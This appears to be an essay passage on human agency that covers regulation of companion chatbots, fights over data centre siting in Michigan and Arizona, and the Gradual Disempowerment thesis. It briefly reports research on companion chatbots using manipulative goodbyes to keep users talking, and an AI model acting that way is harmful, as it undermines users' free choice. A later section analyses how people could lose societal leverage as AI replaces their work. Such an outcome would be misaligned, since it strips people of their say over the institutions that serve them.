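Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) discusses a case of this kind. Ice hockey players knew that helmets prevented injuries, but many went without because the others did and a helmet might put them at a disadvantage. They could still sensibly vote for a rule requiring everyone to wear one. Each player had judged his own situation correctly, but only a joint decision could change it, so the players did not need the rule to protect them from their own bad judgment.

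Social media can work in the same way. Suppose that a student values life on a campus without TikTok at $0. If everyone else uses it, using it is worth -$10 to her, because it wastes her time, and staying off it is worth -$40, because she misses the jokes and the invitations. The value of her own access is then:

-10 - (-40) = 30

Suppose a student would want at least $30 to quit using a product alone, which makes her look like a satisfied customer, but would pay up to $10 for her whole campus to quit. Economists call this a *product market trap*, in which people use a product they would prefer did not exist.

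In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) looked for such traps among more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked users how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked how much users would need if all the other participants at their university had also received an offer to deactivate. Finally, they asked what users would pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students, including themselves, to deactivate. Students had a reason to answer honestly because a randomly drawn offer might be carried out if their answers implied they would accept it.

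| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Asked to quit when others had an offer too | $39 | $37 |
| Offered for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) found that about 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users placed a negative value on the platform's existence. The value was positive for map apps, so a general dislike of technology companies can't explain the result. Fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they wished didn't exist.

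The shares depend on how the question is asked. When asked directly, 57% of Instagram users but only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app. Giving up an app together for a month is a smaller step than abolishing it. The campus-wide deactivation would also go ahead only if two-thirds of students signed up, and participants thought there was about a 45% chance of that happening for Instagram. All the participants were college students, so the sums are weak evidence about children or pensioners.

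The finding may not carry over to companion chatbots. Instagram is more useful to students, and harder for them to avoid, when their friends use it. Martin's evenings with ChatGPT would be much the same if nobody else in his town used it, and his neighbours don't miss invitations by not using it. In this respect, companion chatbots are more like map apps. A parent who keeps her son off Instagram may cut him off from his classmates, but keeping him off a companion app wouldn't have that effect.

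Companions could still affect non-users by making other people less available. If Martin's friends also began spending their evenings with chatbots, he would have fewer people to ring, and his own chatbot would become more attractive. After giving up AI, Zhao and colleagues' participants took some of their questions to friends and colleagues, which suggests that human company depends on how many people are available for it. Researchers could measure the effect by repeating Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment with companion users in one town. Without such evidence, the trap is a weak argument for limiting companions, though it is a good one for limiting social media.

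People may also want a limit because they struggle to keep one themselves, as may be true of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial whose wanting and liking diverged. But such a person needs a limit on her own use, whatever her neighbours do, unlike a hockey player who needs a rule that binds the other team.

### When a limit protects a person's agency

The two laws are very different exercises of societal agency. California's elected legislators passed SB 243 and replaced part of it within a year, and the final Senate vote on Adam's Law was 39 to 0. Voters can therefore influence the rules and reverse them. In China, five agencies wrote the Measures after publishing a draft for comment, and the public cannot vote out the people responsible. However, the Chinese rules have so far done well on the test of whether a decision binds, since three of the country's largest technology companies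 had removed features by the day the rules took effect.

Neither result determines how a law affects the individual, because a democratic majority can take away a choice that a person has good reason to make, and an unelected agency can protect one. By the three tests of individual agency, several of the Chinese rules would leave Martin better off. A service must stop when he asks to leave, which rules out the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues documented. He can copy or delete his chat history. The company must also tell him before it closes the service, if it can, although this gives him no say in the closure.

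Disclosure rules help with endorsement, but current ones require companies to disclose too little. Martin already knows he is talking to an AI, so a pop-up reminding him adds nothing. He would learn more from a short account of how the company chose the model's warmth and what the company gains when he stays longer. If he approved of his evenings with the chatbot after reading that, the state would have less reason to doubt him.

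A limit on chatbots can reduce a child's agency now to protect it later. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), Feinberg argued that adults should keep important options open until a child is old enough to choose among them. A twelve-year-old who learns about love from a companion designed to please her may find it harder to form other expectations of it. This supports the ban on simulated romance more strongly than the bans on opinions and memory. New York's law stops a chatbot from using what a teenager said about her health in an earlier session. This protects her privacy, but a girl with depression will have to explain it again each time. The Straits Times' *New York passes law restricting children’s use of AI chatbots* quotes an industry group's objection that safety should not cut children off from useful tools. The objection has some force against rules like the memory ban.

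A law reduces individual agency most clearly when it takes a companion chatbot away from an adult who understands it, endorses it and could give it up. This happened to some users of Doubao and Qianwen, although no article of the Measures required the companies to withdraw the companions. Regulators can foresee such withdrawals when they make a service costly to run, so they share responsibility with the companies.

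A default limit would interfere with adults much less than a ban would. Companies could set it at two hours a day, as Adam's Law does for children, and let each adult change it without giving a reason. Martin could remove the limit on the first evening, and someone who keeps talking longer than she means to could leave it on.

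## Deciding whether land goes to data centres

Every reply that Martin gets from ChatGPT comes from computers in a data centre, a building or campus that needs land and electricity. The United States had 4,080 data centres in October 2025, a third more than at the end of 2023, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*. Martin may live a thousand miles from the data centre that serves him, but its neighbours put up with the building work, the noise and the loss of farmland whether or not they use AI.

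Disputes over data centre sites are a fairly direct test of societal agency, because anyone can check whether the community's views about the land shaped the decision, whether the decision bound the company, and whether the community could undo it. Individual agency is also at stake, because some landowners want to sell.

### From land option to appeal

Developers usually begin with an *option*, a contract that lets them buy a plot at a fixed price within a set period. If the project fails, they lose only the fee for the option. They then approach local officials, who often sign confidentiality agreements before they see any plans. Companies want secrecy because rivals could otherwise bid for the same land and power, but it leaves residents less time to consider the project.

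Pima County, Arizona, put expiry dates on new agreements in September 2025. A year later, Ferguson (2026) reported in *Another secret data center* that several older ones were still secret, including one for a site near Sahuarita. County records then revealed Project Gravel, a plan for eight buildings on 160 acres there. The Arizona Daily Star's *New 160-acre data center proposed in Sahuarita* reported that contractors had been assessing the land for at least a year.

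The next step depends on zoning, the local rules that list what owners may build on each plot. If the rules already allow a data centre, it is a *permitted use* and the developer needs little more than building permits. If they don't, the developer must ask an elected board to rezone the land, which requires a public hearing. In autumn 2026, Pima County paused data centre development outside its cities for four months. Without the pause, a company could have built a data centre in an industrial zone without a hearing, according to KJZZ's *Pima County hears public input on proposed data center rules* (2026). The county's draft rules would confine data centres larger than 25 acres to about 2.3% of its land and require two hearings and a vote by the elected supervisors.

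A data centre also needs a power supply, and state regulators often have to approve the contract. Michigan's regulator approved the contracts for a data centre in Saline Township *ex parte*, meaning without a full hearing of other parties. For Google's one-gigawatt data centre in Van Buren Township, it held a *contested case*, in which outside parties can submit evidence and question witnesses. Michigan Public's *Michigan regulators OK DTE contracts for Google data center* (2026) reports that Google must pay for at least 80% of its contracted capacity each month, even if it uses less, and must pay these minimum charges for at least 15 years, even if it closes the site sooner. The state's attorney general, Dana Nessel, had argued for a 90% minimum.

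Governors can intervene at this stage too. In August 2026, Greg Abbott of Texas paused approvals for data centres seeking a grid connection, pending an audit. The pause does not ban building data centres.

Tax terms tend to come late, when a project is already hard to stop. Michigan exempts large data centres from its sales and use taxes, and companies then ask local governments to reduce their property tax. Google's local exemption in Van Buren is worth more than $125 million. The county's executive vetoed it, and the county commission overrode him. Finally, either side can go to court, where neighbours usually challenge the procedure and developers challenge a refusal as a breach of their property rights.

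| Step | Who decides | How residents can still change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Land option | Owner and developer | They can't, unless the land is public |
| Confidentiality agreement | Officials and developer | Request records, or press for an expiry date |
| Permitted use | Planning staff | Change the zoning code before anyone applies |
| Rezoning | Elected board | Speak at the hearing and, in some states, petition for a referendum |
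| Grid connection | Utility and state regulator | Join a contested case, usually through a campaign group or the attorney general |
| Tax terms | Local and state governments | Lobby the officials or vote them out |
| Appeal | Judge | Sue, mostly over errors of procedure |

### How Saline Township lost its refusal

Saline Township is a farming community of 2,277 people near Ann Arbor, Michigan. In 2025, the developer Related Digital asked the township's board to rezone 575 acres of farmland for a data centre. The board refused on 10 September by four votes to one. The township's treasurer said that the project conflicted with the master plan and that the emergency services weren't ready for it. Two days later, the landowners and a company affiliated with Related Digital sued.

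They accused the township of *exclusionary zoning*. A Michigan community may not completely exclude a lawful land use if it has suitable land and a demonstrated need for that use exists. Saline's zoning code had an industrial category, but no plot in the township was zoned industrial, so the developer's lawyers called the category "mere window dressing".

The township's lawyers thought the case would be hard to win and warned that the landowners could add a claim for damages. According to one resident, the lawyers also mentioned a $50 million judgment against another Michigan community. The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, told Planet Detroit (2025) that such a judgment was rare but not impossible. A judgment of that size would have cost Saline about $22,000 per resident.

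At the start of October, after more than two hours in closed session, the board voted four to one to settle, with only the township's supervisor, James Marion, voting against. In WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025), Lucas says the vote was "not a choice between do we want it or not".

The settlement lets Related Digital build on 250 of the 575 acres. In return, the company agreed to pay $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and community projects, to use no water for cooling, and to restore the land if the data centre closes. It also said the township would receive at least $1.6 million a year in revenue and local schools $8 million.

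The board used its legal power to refuse a rezoning, but the refusal lasted three weeks. The township may have had formal control without effective control, but this is uncertain because no court ruled on whether the refusal was lawful. If the rule against exclusionary zoning applied, the township had less formal control than its vote suggested. To find out, it would have had to risk a judgment it could not afford. A city with an industrial estate and a large legal department might have taken that risk, so Saline's effective control depended partly on whether it could pay to defend its decision.

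In January 2026, the board rezoned the site as industrial, and residents began trying to force a referendum. Two weeks later, the board unanimously changed the land back to agricultural. Sheldon reports in *Saline Twp Rescinds Industrial Zoning, Ends Data Center Referendum Path* that David Landry, a lawyer for the township, reasoned that the settlement now determined what the company could build regardless of zoning, and that agricultural zoning would keep out other industry if the data centre ever closed. The change was a sensible precaution, but it left residents with no rezoning to vote on, and Michigan residents cannot hold a referendum on a court settlement. OpenAI and Oracle's 1.4-gigawatt data centre is therefore being built on land zoned for agriculture.

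A resident, Kathryn Haushalter, tried to join the lawsuit and have the settlement set aside, arguing that the board had not approved it in public. A judge turned her down in February, as Planet Detroit reported.

The township did keep some control over the terms. The settlement limits noise to 55 decibels, whereas Pima County's planners proposed a limit of 75, which allows a hundred times the sound intensity. The settlement also required the township to grant a tax break. Gardner's *As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask* (2026) puts the companies' request at $147 million a year, or about $327,000 for each of the 450 on-site jobs they promised. The companies based their request on a valuation of $43 billion, but the board used the settlement's figure of $4.8 billion and added a clause that lets local governments reclaim the money if the project fails to meet certain conditions (Michigan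 Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026)). If the tax break shrinks in proportion, it will be worth about $16 million a year.

### Decisions that held and decisions that didn't

Saline's residents lost the final say over a data centre that their township board had refused. In Augusta Township, in the same county, the board approved a rezoning for a data centre, but residents got the final say because Michigan law lets them petition for a vote on a rezoning. *Augusta Township voters overturn Data Center rezoning* (Meerschaert, 2026) reports that they overturned it by nearly nine to one in August 2026.

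Augusta's refusal has held so far, but by December Michigan's environmental regulator had received preliminary plans for another site in the township. The state linked the plans to the developer of Google's Van Buren data centre (Allnutt (2026), in *Google data center developer eyes Augusta Township for another project*).

Tucson's refusal of Project Blue is better known but achieved less. In August 2025, the city council voted unanimously not to annex the site, which lay just outside the city, and so not to supply it with city water. The council controlled annexation and city water but not building on land outside the city, and Pima County's supervisors had already approved the site's sale and rezoning. The developer went ahead under the county's rules with a design that needs less water, and expects to finish in 2028, according to *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals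 multiply* (Kunichoff, 2026).

In December 2023, supervisors in Prince William County, Virginia, voted to rezone about 2,100 acres next to a Civil War battlefield for the Digital Gateway, one of the largest data centre complexes ever proposed. In August 2025, a judge declared the rezonings void because the county had not given proper notice of the hearing, and the developers appealed. Such a ruling protects residents' right to take part, but a board can usually hold the hearing again and reach the same decision. In December 2026, a judge found that Lenox Township, Michigan, had failed to notify local utilities of a rezoning hearing, so the hearing was postponed (Smiley, 2026, *Mich. Zoning Act Violation Delays Data Center Public Hearing*).

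Dutch voters helped stop a planned Meta data centre. In December 2021, the council of Zeewolde narrowly approved the project on 166 hectares of farmland, part of which belonged to the state. Three months later, a local party that opposed it came first in the council elections, and the Dutch senate asked the government to hold back from selling the state's land. Meta dropped the plan in July 2022. The national government also paused new permits for the largest data centres while it wrote siting rules, which now restrict such centres mainly to two northern municipalities. Zeewolde's residents could reverse their council's decision partly because Meta still needed the state's land.

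### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres. They favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Some measures banned data centres above a certain size, while others required public hearings or paused approvals for a few months. Other outlets give different totals. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* cites 47 measures, two of them still uncounted.

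These were town, county and city votes, so no state as a whole banned anything, although a headline in The New Republic suggests otherwise. The magazine's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) also cites an August survey by Heatmap, a climate news site, in which 75% of Americans opposed data centres in their own community.

Some of the year's local votes on data centres were not binding. In an advisory vote in Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% of voters said that the council should not approve AI data centres (Miller (2026), in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*). Voters in Wrightstown, Wisconsin, had earlier rejected data centres by 1,033 to 151, also in an advisory vote. One voter there told reporters that if the village board ignored the result, residents would have to change the board (NBC 26's *Village of Wrightstown voters say 'no' to data center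 development*).

Even binding votes may come too late. Piqua, Ohio, banned data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. A year earlier, its commissioners had approved a $1 billion data centre for Meta on 600 acres of city land, using an emergency procedure that skipped the usual three readings. The city says it doesn't know whether the ban affects that project. In many states, developers with a valid approval have *vested rights*, which later rule changes cannot take away. Voters also recalled three commissioners who had approved the data centre, but it may still be built.

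Voters in Urbana, Ohio, set a stricter limit of 7.5 megawatts. The developer Thor Equities, which was also behind the rejected project in Augusta, had already sued the city over earlier restrictions. It has offered Urbana $50 million to settle, and the city could owe more than $100 million in damages if it continues the case and loses (WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026)). Urbana's council faces much the same decision as Saline's board did, although Urbana's voters have made their position clearer than Saline's could.

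Nobody has a reliable count of how many projects local opposition has stopped permanently. Data Center Watch, a research firm, estimated that opposition had blocked or delayed projects worth $64 billion by March 2025. That figure is now old, and it doesn't separate cancelled projects from delayed ones. Bans can benefit companies that already have permission. National Law Review points out that existing data centres face less competition where new ones are hard to build, and may be able to charge higher rents.

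### Control lost before a vote

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes described three faces of power. The first is the ability to win an open disagreement. The second is the ability to keep an issue off the agenda, so that nobody ever decides on it. The third is the ability to shape what others want. Lukes thought this was the most effective kind, because people who have come to want an outcome will not object to it.

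One of his examples came from Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago adopted rules against air pollution in 1949, but Gary, which U.S. Steel dominated, did not until 1962. Crenson found that the company had hardly fought the rules in Gary. Officials there expected it to object, which was enough to keep the subject from coming up. A record of votes and speeches would not have shown the company's influence.

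There are many ways to control the agenda in a data centre dispute. A confidentiality agreement postpones public debate until the company has its site and its plans, and zoning that makes data centres a permitted use removes the hearing. When Saline's board settled, residents did not know who would use the data centre. OpenAI and Oracle announced their plans on 30 October 2025, two weeks after the settlement reached the court. In Cochise County, Arizona, SpaceX named its proposed data centre Colossus 3 and published a construction timetable before any local body had voted (KJZZ's *Planned mega data center in Cochise County revealed as SpaceX's Colossus 3* (2026)). Such an announcement can make approval seem inevitable, even though it does not bind officials.

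Showing that people's wants have been shaped is much harder. At the ceremony for the Saline project in June 2026, the developer's chairman announced $10 million for a local recreation centre (WEMU's *Developers of Saline Township data center promise to be good neighbors* (2026)). A resident may come to like the project because of a new swimming pool, which is an ordinary reason to change one's mind. His support would be more doubtful if it depended on not knowing the terms of the project's power contracts. Nessel complains that the public versions were so heavily redacted that nobody could check the claim that other customers won't pay more. Under the endorsement test, what matters is whether the resident would still support the project after reading the full contracts. Other residents may have stopped objecting only because they thought they had lost, much as Elster's fox stopped wanting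 the grapes he couldn't reach.

Critics of Lukes reply that this reasoning lets an observer dismiss any opinion he dislikes as the product of power. This is a real danger, and it applies to opponents of data centres too. Related Digital's spokesperson said that Saline residents had heard about other sites with hundreds of generators and wrongly expected the same at theirs. Opposition based on that mistake would fail the endorsement test, as would support based on hidden contracts. The test is fair only if supporters and opponents get the same information.

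Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) helps explain why companies often have the stronger bargaining position. People unhappy with an organisation can leave (*exit*) or stay and complain (*voice*). A credible threat of exit makes others listen. But if the members who care most about quality leave first, the organisation loses the people most likely to press for improvement.

A developer with only an option on a plot can walk away at little expense, and towns that want its tax revenue know this. A farmer in Saline who leaves gives up his home and perhaps his livelihood. If the residents who most object to the data centre sell their homes and move, officials will hear fewer objections at the next board meeting and may take this for acceptance.

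Bargaining power shifts once construction begins. By then the company has invested billions of dollars, and the utility has built power lines and power stations that other customers may have to pay for if the company leaves. Google's minimum charges and Saline's power to reclaim its tax break both make leaving more expensive. These terms do not give residents a veto, but they make it harder for the company to abandon its promises. Communities have most to gain by negotiating them before construction, while the developer still needs their approval.

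### Which public should decide

Saline's landowners sued alongside the developer. A farmer nearing retirement may never get a better offer for his fields, and a refusal to rezone restricts what he can do with the most valuable thing he owns. Selling is his goal, and he may well endorse it on reflection. By refusing, the township would exercise societal agency but reduce his individual agency. But his sale also affects neighbours who never agreed to it. He can't revise his choice once the fields are under concrete, although the settlement requires the company to restore the land eventually.

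Some residents welcome data centres. In December 2026, more than 200 people in Cochise County attended a meeting about Colossus 3. Melissa DiPesa, who grew up and raised her children in the area, said that rural families struggle to pay for the car, insurance and fuel their children need to reach jobs in Tucson. She saw the data centre as an opportunity (KJZZ's *Dozens pack into Cochise County town hall event* (2026)). In Saline, the promised $1.6 million a year, about $700 per resident, is a large sum for a small rural government.

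States also have good reason to limit local control, because towns can ignore the interests of people who have no vote there. Laws against exclusionary zoning date from the early twentieth century, when towns used zoning to keep out poorer families and minorities. Those families had no vote in the towns that excluded them, and a state that overrules such a town protects them. Data centre companies are far less sympathetic than families looking for a home, but most of the people who would use or benefit from a data centre also have no vote in the town where it would be built.

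A national public may want AI that every locality would rather see built elsewhere. Heatmap's 75% opposed data centres in their own community, which is compatible with wanting the services those data centres provide. Suppose, with invented figures, that a data centre is worth $2 a year to each of Michigan's ten million people but costs each of a township's 2,300 residents $3,000 a year in noise, traffic and lost countryside:

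Gain to the state: 10,000,000 × $2 = $20 million
Loss to the township: 2,300 × $3,000 = $6.9 million

The township will refuse, even though Michigan as a whole would gain from the project. If the rest of the state paid each township resident $4,000 a year, at a total cost of $9.2 million, everyone would be better off.

This argument supports generous payments to host communities, but it works only if a community is free to refuse, since otherwise its acceptance doesn't show that the payment was large enough. Saline accepted its $14 million under the threat of a damages claim. Tim Bruneau, a resident, thought the township should have asked for significantly more or declined to settle. He may be right, but we can't tell from a settlement reached under that pressure what price, if any, residents would have freely accepted.

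State governments could settle such conflicts openly by taking over the decision. Michigan already does this for renewable energy, under a 2023 law that doesn't cover data centres. The state can approve a solar or wind farm if local rules are stricter than the law allows. In November 2026, the state's supreme court upheld most of the law but ruled that every local government a project touches counts as affected, even if another one controls the zoning (WKAR's *Michigan Supreme Court upholds renewable energy law over townships' challenge* (2026)).

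Other states have moved towards restricting data centres. Oregon has paused certain permits for new and expanded ones. Campaigners in Ohio want a constitutional amendment on the 2027 ballot that would ban data centres above 25 megawatts statewide. The ban would support the 18 communities that voted for limits but overrule any town that wanted a large data centre. President Trump has urged Americans to let the industry build. Two members of Congress proposed a bill in 2025 that would order a study of how data centres affect rural areas but would not change who approves them.

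One principle in political theory is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin argued that this principle, taken seriously, would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything, because nobody can know whom a decision will affect before it is made. Equal votes would also let millions of people with a tiny stake in Saline outvote its 2,277 residents.

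Splitting the decision between the state and local residents is more workable. A statewide body should decide how much electricity goes to data centres and who pays for the power lines, because those choices affect every customer. Residents know much more about a particular field and bear most of the harm from losing it, so they should be able to choose between sites and set conditions. If the wider public overrules them, it should do so through a separate decision, give its reasons and compensate them.

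Michigan's public never quite made such a decision about Saline. The legislature had passed a tax exemption, the governor praised the project, and regulators approved its power supply without a full hearing. But a private developer and a few landowners chose the site, and they overcame the township's refusal using a general zoning rule. Defenders of the outcome can fairly answer that this rule also came from the people of Michigan, through their constitution and courts, but nobody accountable to the whole state had to decide that this township should host this data centre.

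The local body that approves a project can also represent too few of the people the project affects. SpaceX has asked for six gigawatts for Colossus 3, enough for 4.5 million homes, a million more than Arizona has. Yet the county's planning commission, which was due to vote on 9 December, could approve the use of the land by a simple majority. The elected supervisors would vote only if they chose to appeal. The people of Phoenix have no vote on the planning commission, although the project may draw power from other parts of the state. They help elect the Arizona Corporation Commission, which must still approve the power contracts.

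## A state that no longer depends on its people's work

Saline Township will depend a little less on its residents once its data centre starts paying it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, January 2025) considers what would happen if states and economies stopped needing most people's work. It argues that people would gradually lose societal agency and might never recover it, even if no AI system disobeyed an order or tried to seize power.

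### Why being needed matters

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies treat people as well as they do partly because people can vote, sue and take their custom elsewhere, and partly because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. A government that ruins the people it depends on also ruins itself. The American federal government, for example, gets about five-sixths of its revenue from individual income tax and payroll taxes, most of which people pay out of their wages.

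History gives this premise fair support. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage argue that railways made armies of millions practical and that precise long-range weapons later made them less useful. Scheve and Stasavage's *Taxing the Rich* (2016) found that governments raised taxes on the rich most steeply around wars fought by such armies, when it seemed unfair to conscript ordinary men without also taxing the rich more heavily. Being needed as soldiers gave those men a claim on the state. Nobody has worked out how much of a modern welfare state depends on claims like this and how much on votes or ordinary decency.

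The second premise is a forecast that AI could end this dependence. Earlier machines took over some kinds of work, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could eventually do both the old jobs and the new ones. It could also write songs, assess taxes and guard borders. AI systems already do parts of many jobs, but no country has yet shown that it can manage without most of its workforce.

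The third premise is that whoever replaces people first gains a competitive advantage. A firm that keeps its human staff while its rivals run on cheaper AI loses customers, and an army whose officers check every target may lose battles. This pressure can lead to people being replaced even if nobody wants that outcome. Economists have documented this kind of pressure among firms for two centuries. It is less certain that states would replace their own officials for the same reason, because states rarely go out of business and often keep inefficient arrangements for decades. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI first. If those teams win on speed while their human members suffer situational disempowerment, work could drift away from human values before AI replaces anybody.

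Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another. People who earn less can give less to campaigns and spend less on newspapers, while companies that profit from AI have more money to press for laws that favour replacing more people with AI. As this replacement becomes normal, fewer people think to object to it.

Culture may also lose an old safeguard against harmful ideas. Until now, a group whose ideas left its members too ill or idle to work tended to lose out to other groups. If AI does the work, a society can grow richer whatever its people believe. Tom Davidson calls this a great point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, though he doubts much of the wider argument.

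Some of these links are familiar, such as the one between money and lobbying, but the full loop is a forecast. The same links can also work in people's favour. A government that still answers to voters can tax AI companies and pay for independent journalism, which helps keep the government answerable. Kulveit and colleagues give competition as their reason for expecting the harmful version to prevail.

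In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn against treating evidence for one step of such an argument as evidence for the whole argument. The argument here needs four forecasts to come true: AI can replace most people, institutions let it, the losses reinforce one another, and people cannot undo them. If each forecast has a 70% chance of coming true once the earlier ones have, the conclusion has only about a 24% chance, which is still high for a permanent loss.

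### What a general strike would threaten

Workers' bargaining power depends on how much their work is needed. Suppose, for illustration, that human work produces 60% of a country's output and machines produce the rest without human help. A general strike then threatens 60% of output. If the human share falls to 10%, a general strike threatens only 10%.

Suppose also that workers and the owners of the machines split the gains from a deal evenly. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard model, predicts this split when the two sides are equally patient and have nothing else to bargain over. If output is 100, a strike leaves the owners with the 40 that the machines produce. A deal adds 60, so each side gets 30 of it.

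| | Output | Lost in a strike | Workers get | Owners get | Owners' loss in a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human work is 60% | 100 | 60 | 30 | 70 | 43% |
| Human work is 10% | 100 | 10 | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Human work is 10% and output is ten times larger | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 950 | 5% |

Workers in the last row are two-thirds richer than those in the first, but the owners could withstand a strike without much trouble. Workers' income can therefore rise while their leverage falls.

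British coal miners lost bargaining power when the government came to depend less on their work, even though their voting rights had not changed. In the winter of 1973–74, most of the country's electricity came from coal, and the miners' industrial action put much of industry on a three-day week. The prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election over it and lost. When the miners struck again in 1984, the government had stockpiled coal and power stations burned more oil. The miners stayed out for almost a year and went back without a deal.

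The illustration leaves out votes, law and ownership. Workers who cannot win a strike can still elect a government that taxes the owners, and courts can enforce a minimum wage whether or not employers fear a strike. If the workers own half the machines, they receive half of the machines' income as well as their wages.

It also assumes that machines can run without people, which for now is mostly false. Workers' share of income measures what employers pay them, but the economy would lose far more than that if they all stayed at home. Power stations would begin to fail within days. A small group of people whose work is irreplaceable may have more leverage than a large group whose work is useful but replaceable, so a fall in human work to 10% of output would weaken people much less if the machines could not run without that 10%.

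### States that live on oil

A few governments already get most of their income from something other than their people's work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future state that taxes AI to a *rentier state*, which lives on income from a resource such as oil. The paper argues that rentier states have little incentive to look after their people, and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments give citizens free health care and schooling and employ many of them. Saudi and Omani citizens do, however, have little say in how their rulers govern.

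In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy, even after adjusting for income, religion and other factors. The pattern held outside the Middle East and for other minerals, but not for exports such as crops.

He examined three explanations and found at least some support for each. Rulers with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people have less reason to demand a say in government. These rulers can also pay for larger security forces. Growth based on oil does not move people into the skilled, specialised jobs that elsewhere gave workers bargaining power. This third explanation is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear from AI.

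In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) disputed the finding that oil makes countries less democratic. They argued that researchers who compare oil states with other states can mistake a country's older features for effects of oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was a monarchy before anyone drilled there. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, some of them back to 1800, and checked whether each became less democratic as it came to rely more on resources. Generally it did not, and any effect they found tended to favour democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, also used evidence over time and found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three standard measures of democracy and civil rights.

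Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long series hides a turning point. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil, so rulers had little of it to spend. Then governments took over the industry, and from around 1980 the harm to democracy appears in Haber and Menaldo's own data. I think this is the most instructive part of the dispute for AI, because it suggests that a windfall's effect depends on who collects it.

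The evidence from Latin America is similar. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Dunning's explanation is that in very unequal countries, oil money lets a government pay for public services without taxing the rich, who then have less reason to fear elections. Profits from AI might not have that effect, because they would go first to private companies, whose owners would have good reason to fear a government that wanted to redistribute those profits.

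Norway is the standard counterexample. It was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969. The state takes 78% of oil companies' profits in tax and puts its petroleum income into a fund worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, more than $350,000 per Norwegian. Parliament decides how much to spend, under a guideline of about 3% of the fund a year. But the state still depends on its people, most of whom work as adults and pay high taxes. Norway's experience is therefore good evidence that strong institutions can survive a windfall, but not that they would survive if the state could do without its workers.

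Kuwait comes closer to that. Its citizens pay no income tax and foreigners do most of the work, so the state depends little on its citizens for revenue or labour. Kuwaitis first elected a parliament in 1963, and its members have often challenged ministers. Kuwaitis' views have shaped many decisions, but their parliament could not stop the emir from suspending it in 1976, in 1986 and again in May 2024, the last time for up to four years.

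The comparison with oil states is only suggestive. Most of the evidence is about dictatorships that stay dictatorships, not established democracies that decay. Oil states also still need people to do the work, even if they are foreigners, and to serve in the police and the army. AI could in principle replace all of these people, which no oil state has ever been able to do.

### Jobs and wages so far

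The clearest sign of AI replacing people is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen use records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for millions of Americans. In 2025 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, puts young people's employment in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers.

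Rising interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology may explain part of the gap. Even if AI explains all of it, few jobs are affected. If people aged 22 to 25 make up about 8% of the workforce and a fifth of them are in the most exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall amounts to 0.3% of all jobs, and some of those affected will have found other work. The finding matters more as an early sign, because a firm that hires fewer beginners will have fewer experienced staff in ten years and may then have to rely on AI for work it could once have given to people.

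The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, has been falling for decades. In the US, it was above 60% of business output outside farming for most of the second half of the twentieth century. By the third quarter of 2025 it was about 54%, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began its series in 1947. Most of the fall came before ChatGPT existed. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), Karabarbounis and Neiman found a worldwide drop of about five percentage points since around 1980 and attributed roughly half of it to cheaper machines and software. Other economists blame weaker unions, competition from imports or the growth of a few very large firms.

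Public social spending in rich countries rose from about 15% of GDP in 1980 to about 21% in recent years, even as labour's share of income fell. Much of the rise went to pensioners, who mostly do no paid work but vote in large numbers. Governments evidently don't serve people only in proportion to their economic weight. A modest decline in labour's share hasn't made democracies abandon their people, though a far larger one might.

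The argument depends on that larger decline, and the data are far from showing it. Employers, ministries and armies would have to be able to manage for years without most people, including electricians, nurses and police officers. A hiring gap among young programmers and call-centre staff is equally consistent with the start of such a change and with an ordinary shift in the labour market, like the one that typists and bank clerks went through.

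### What people would still have

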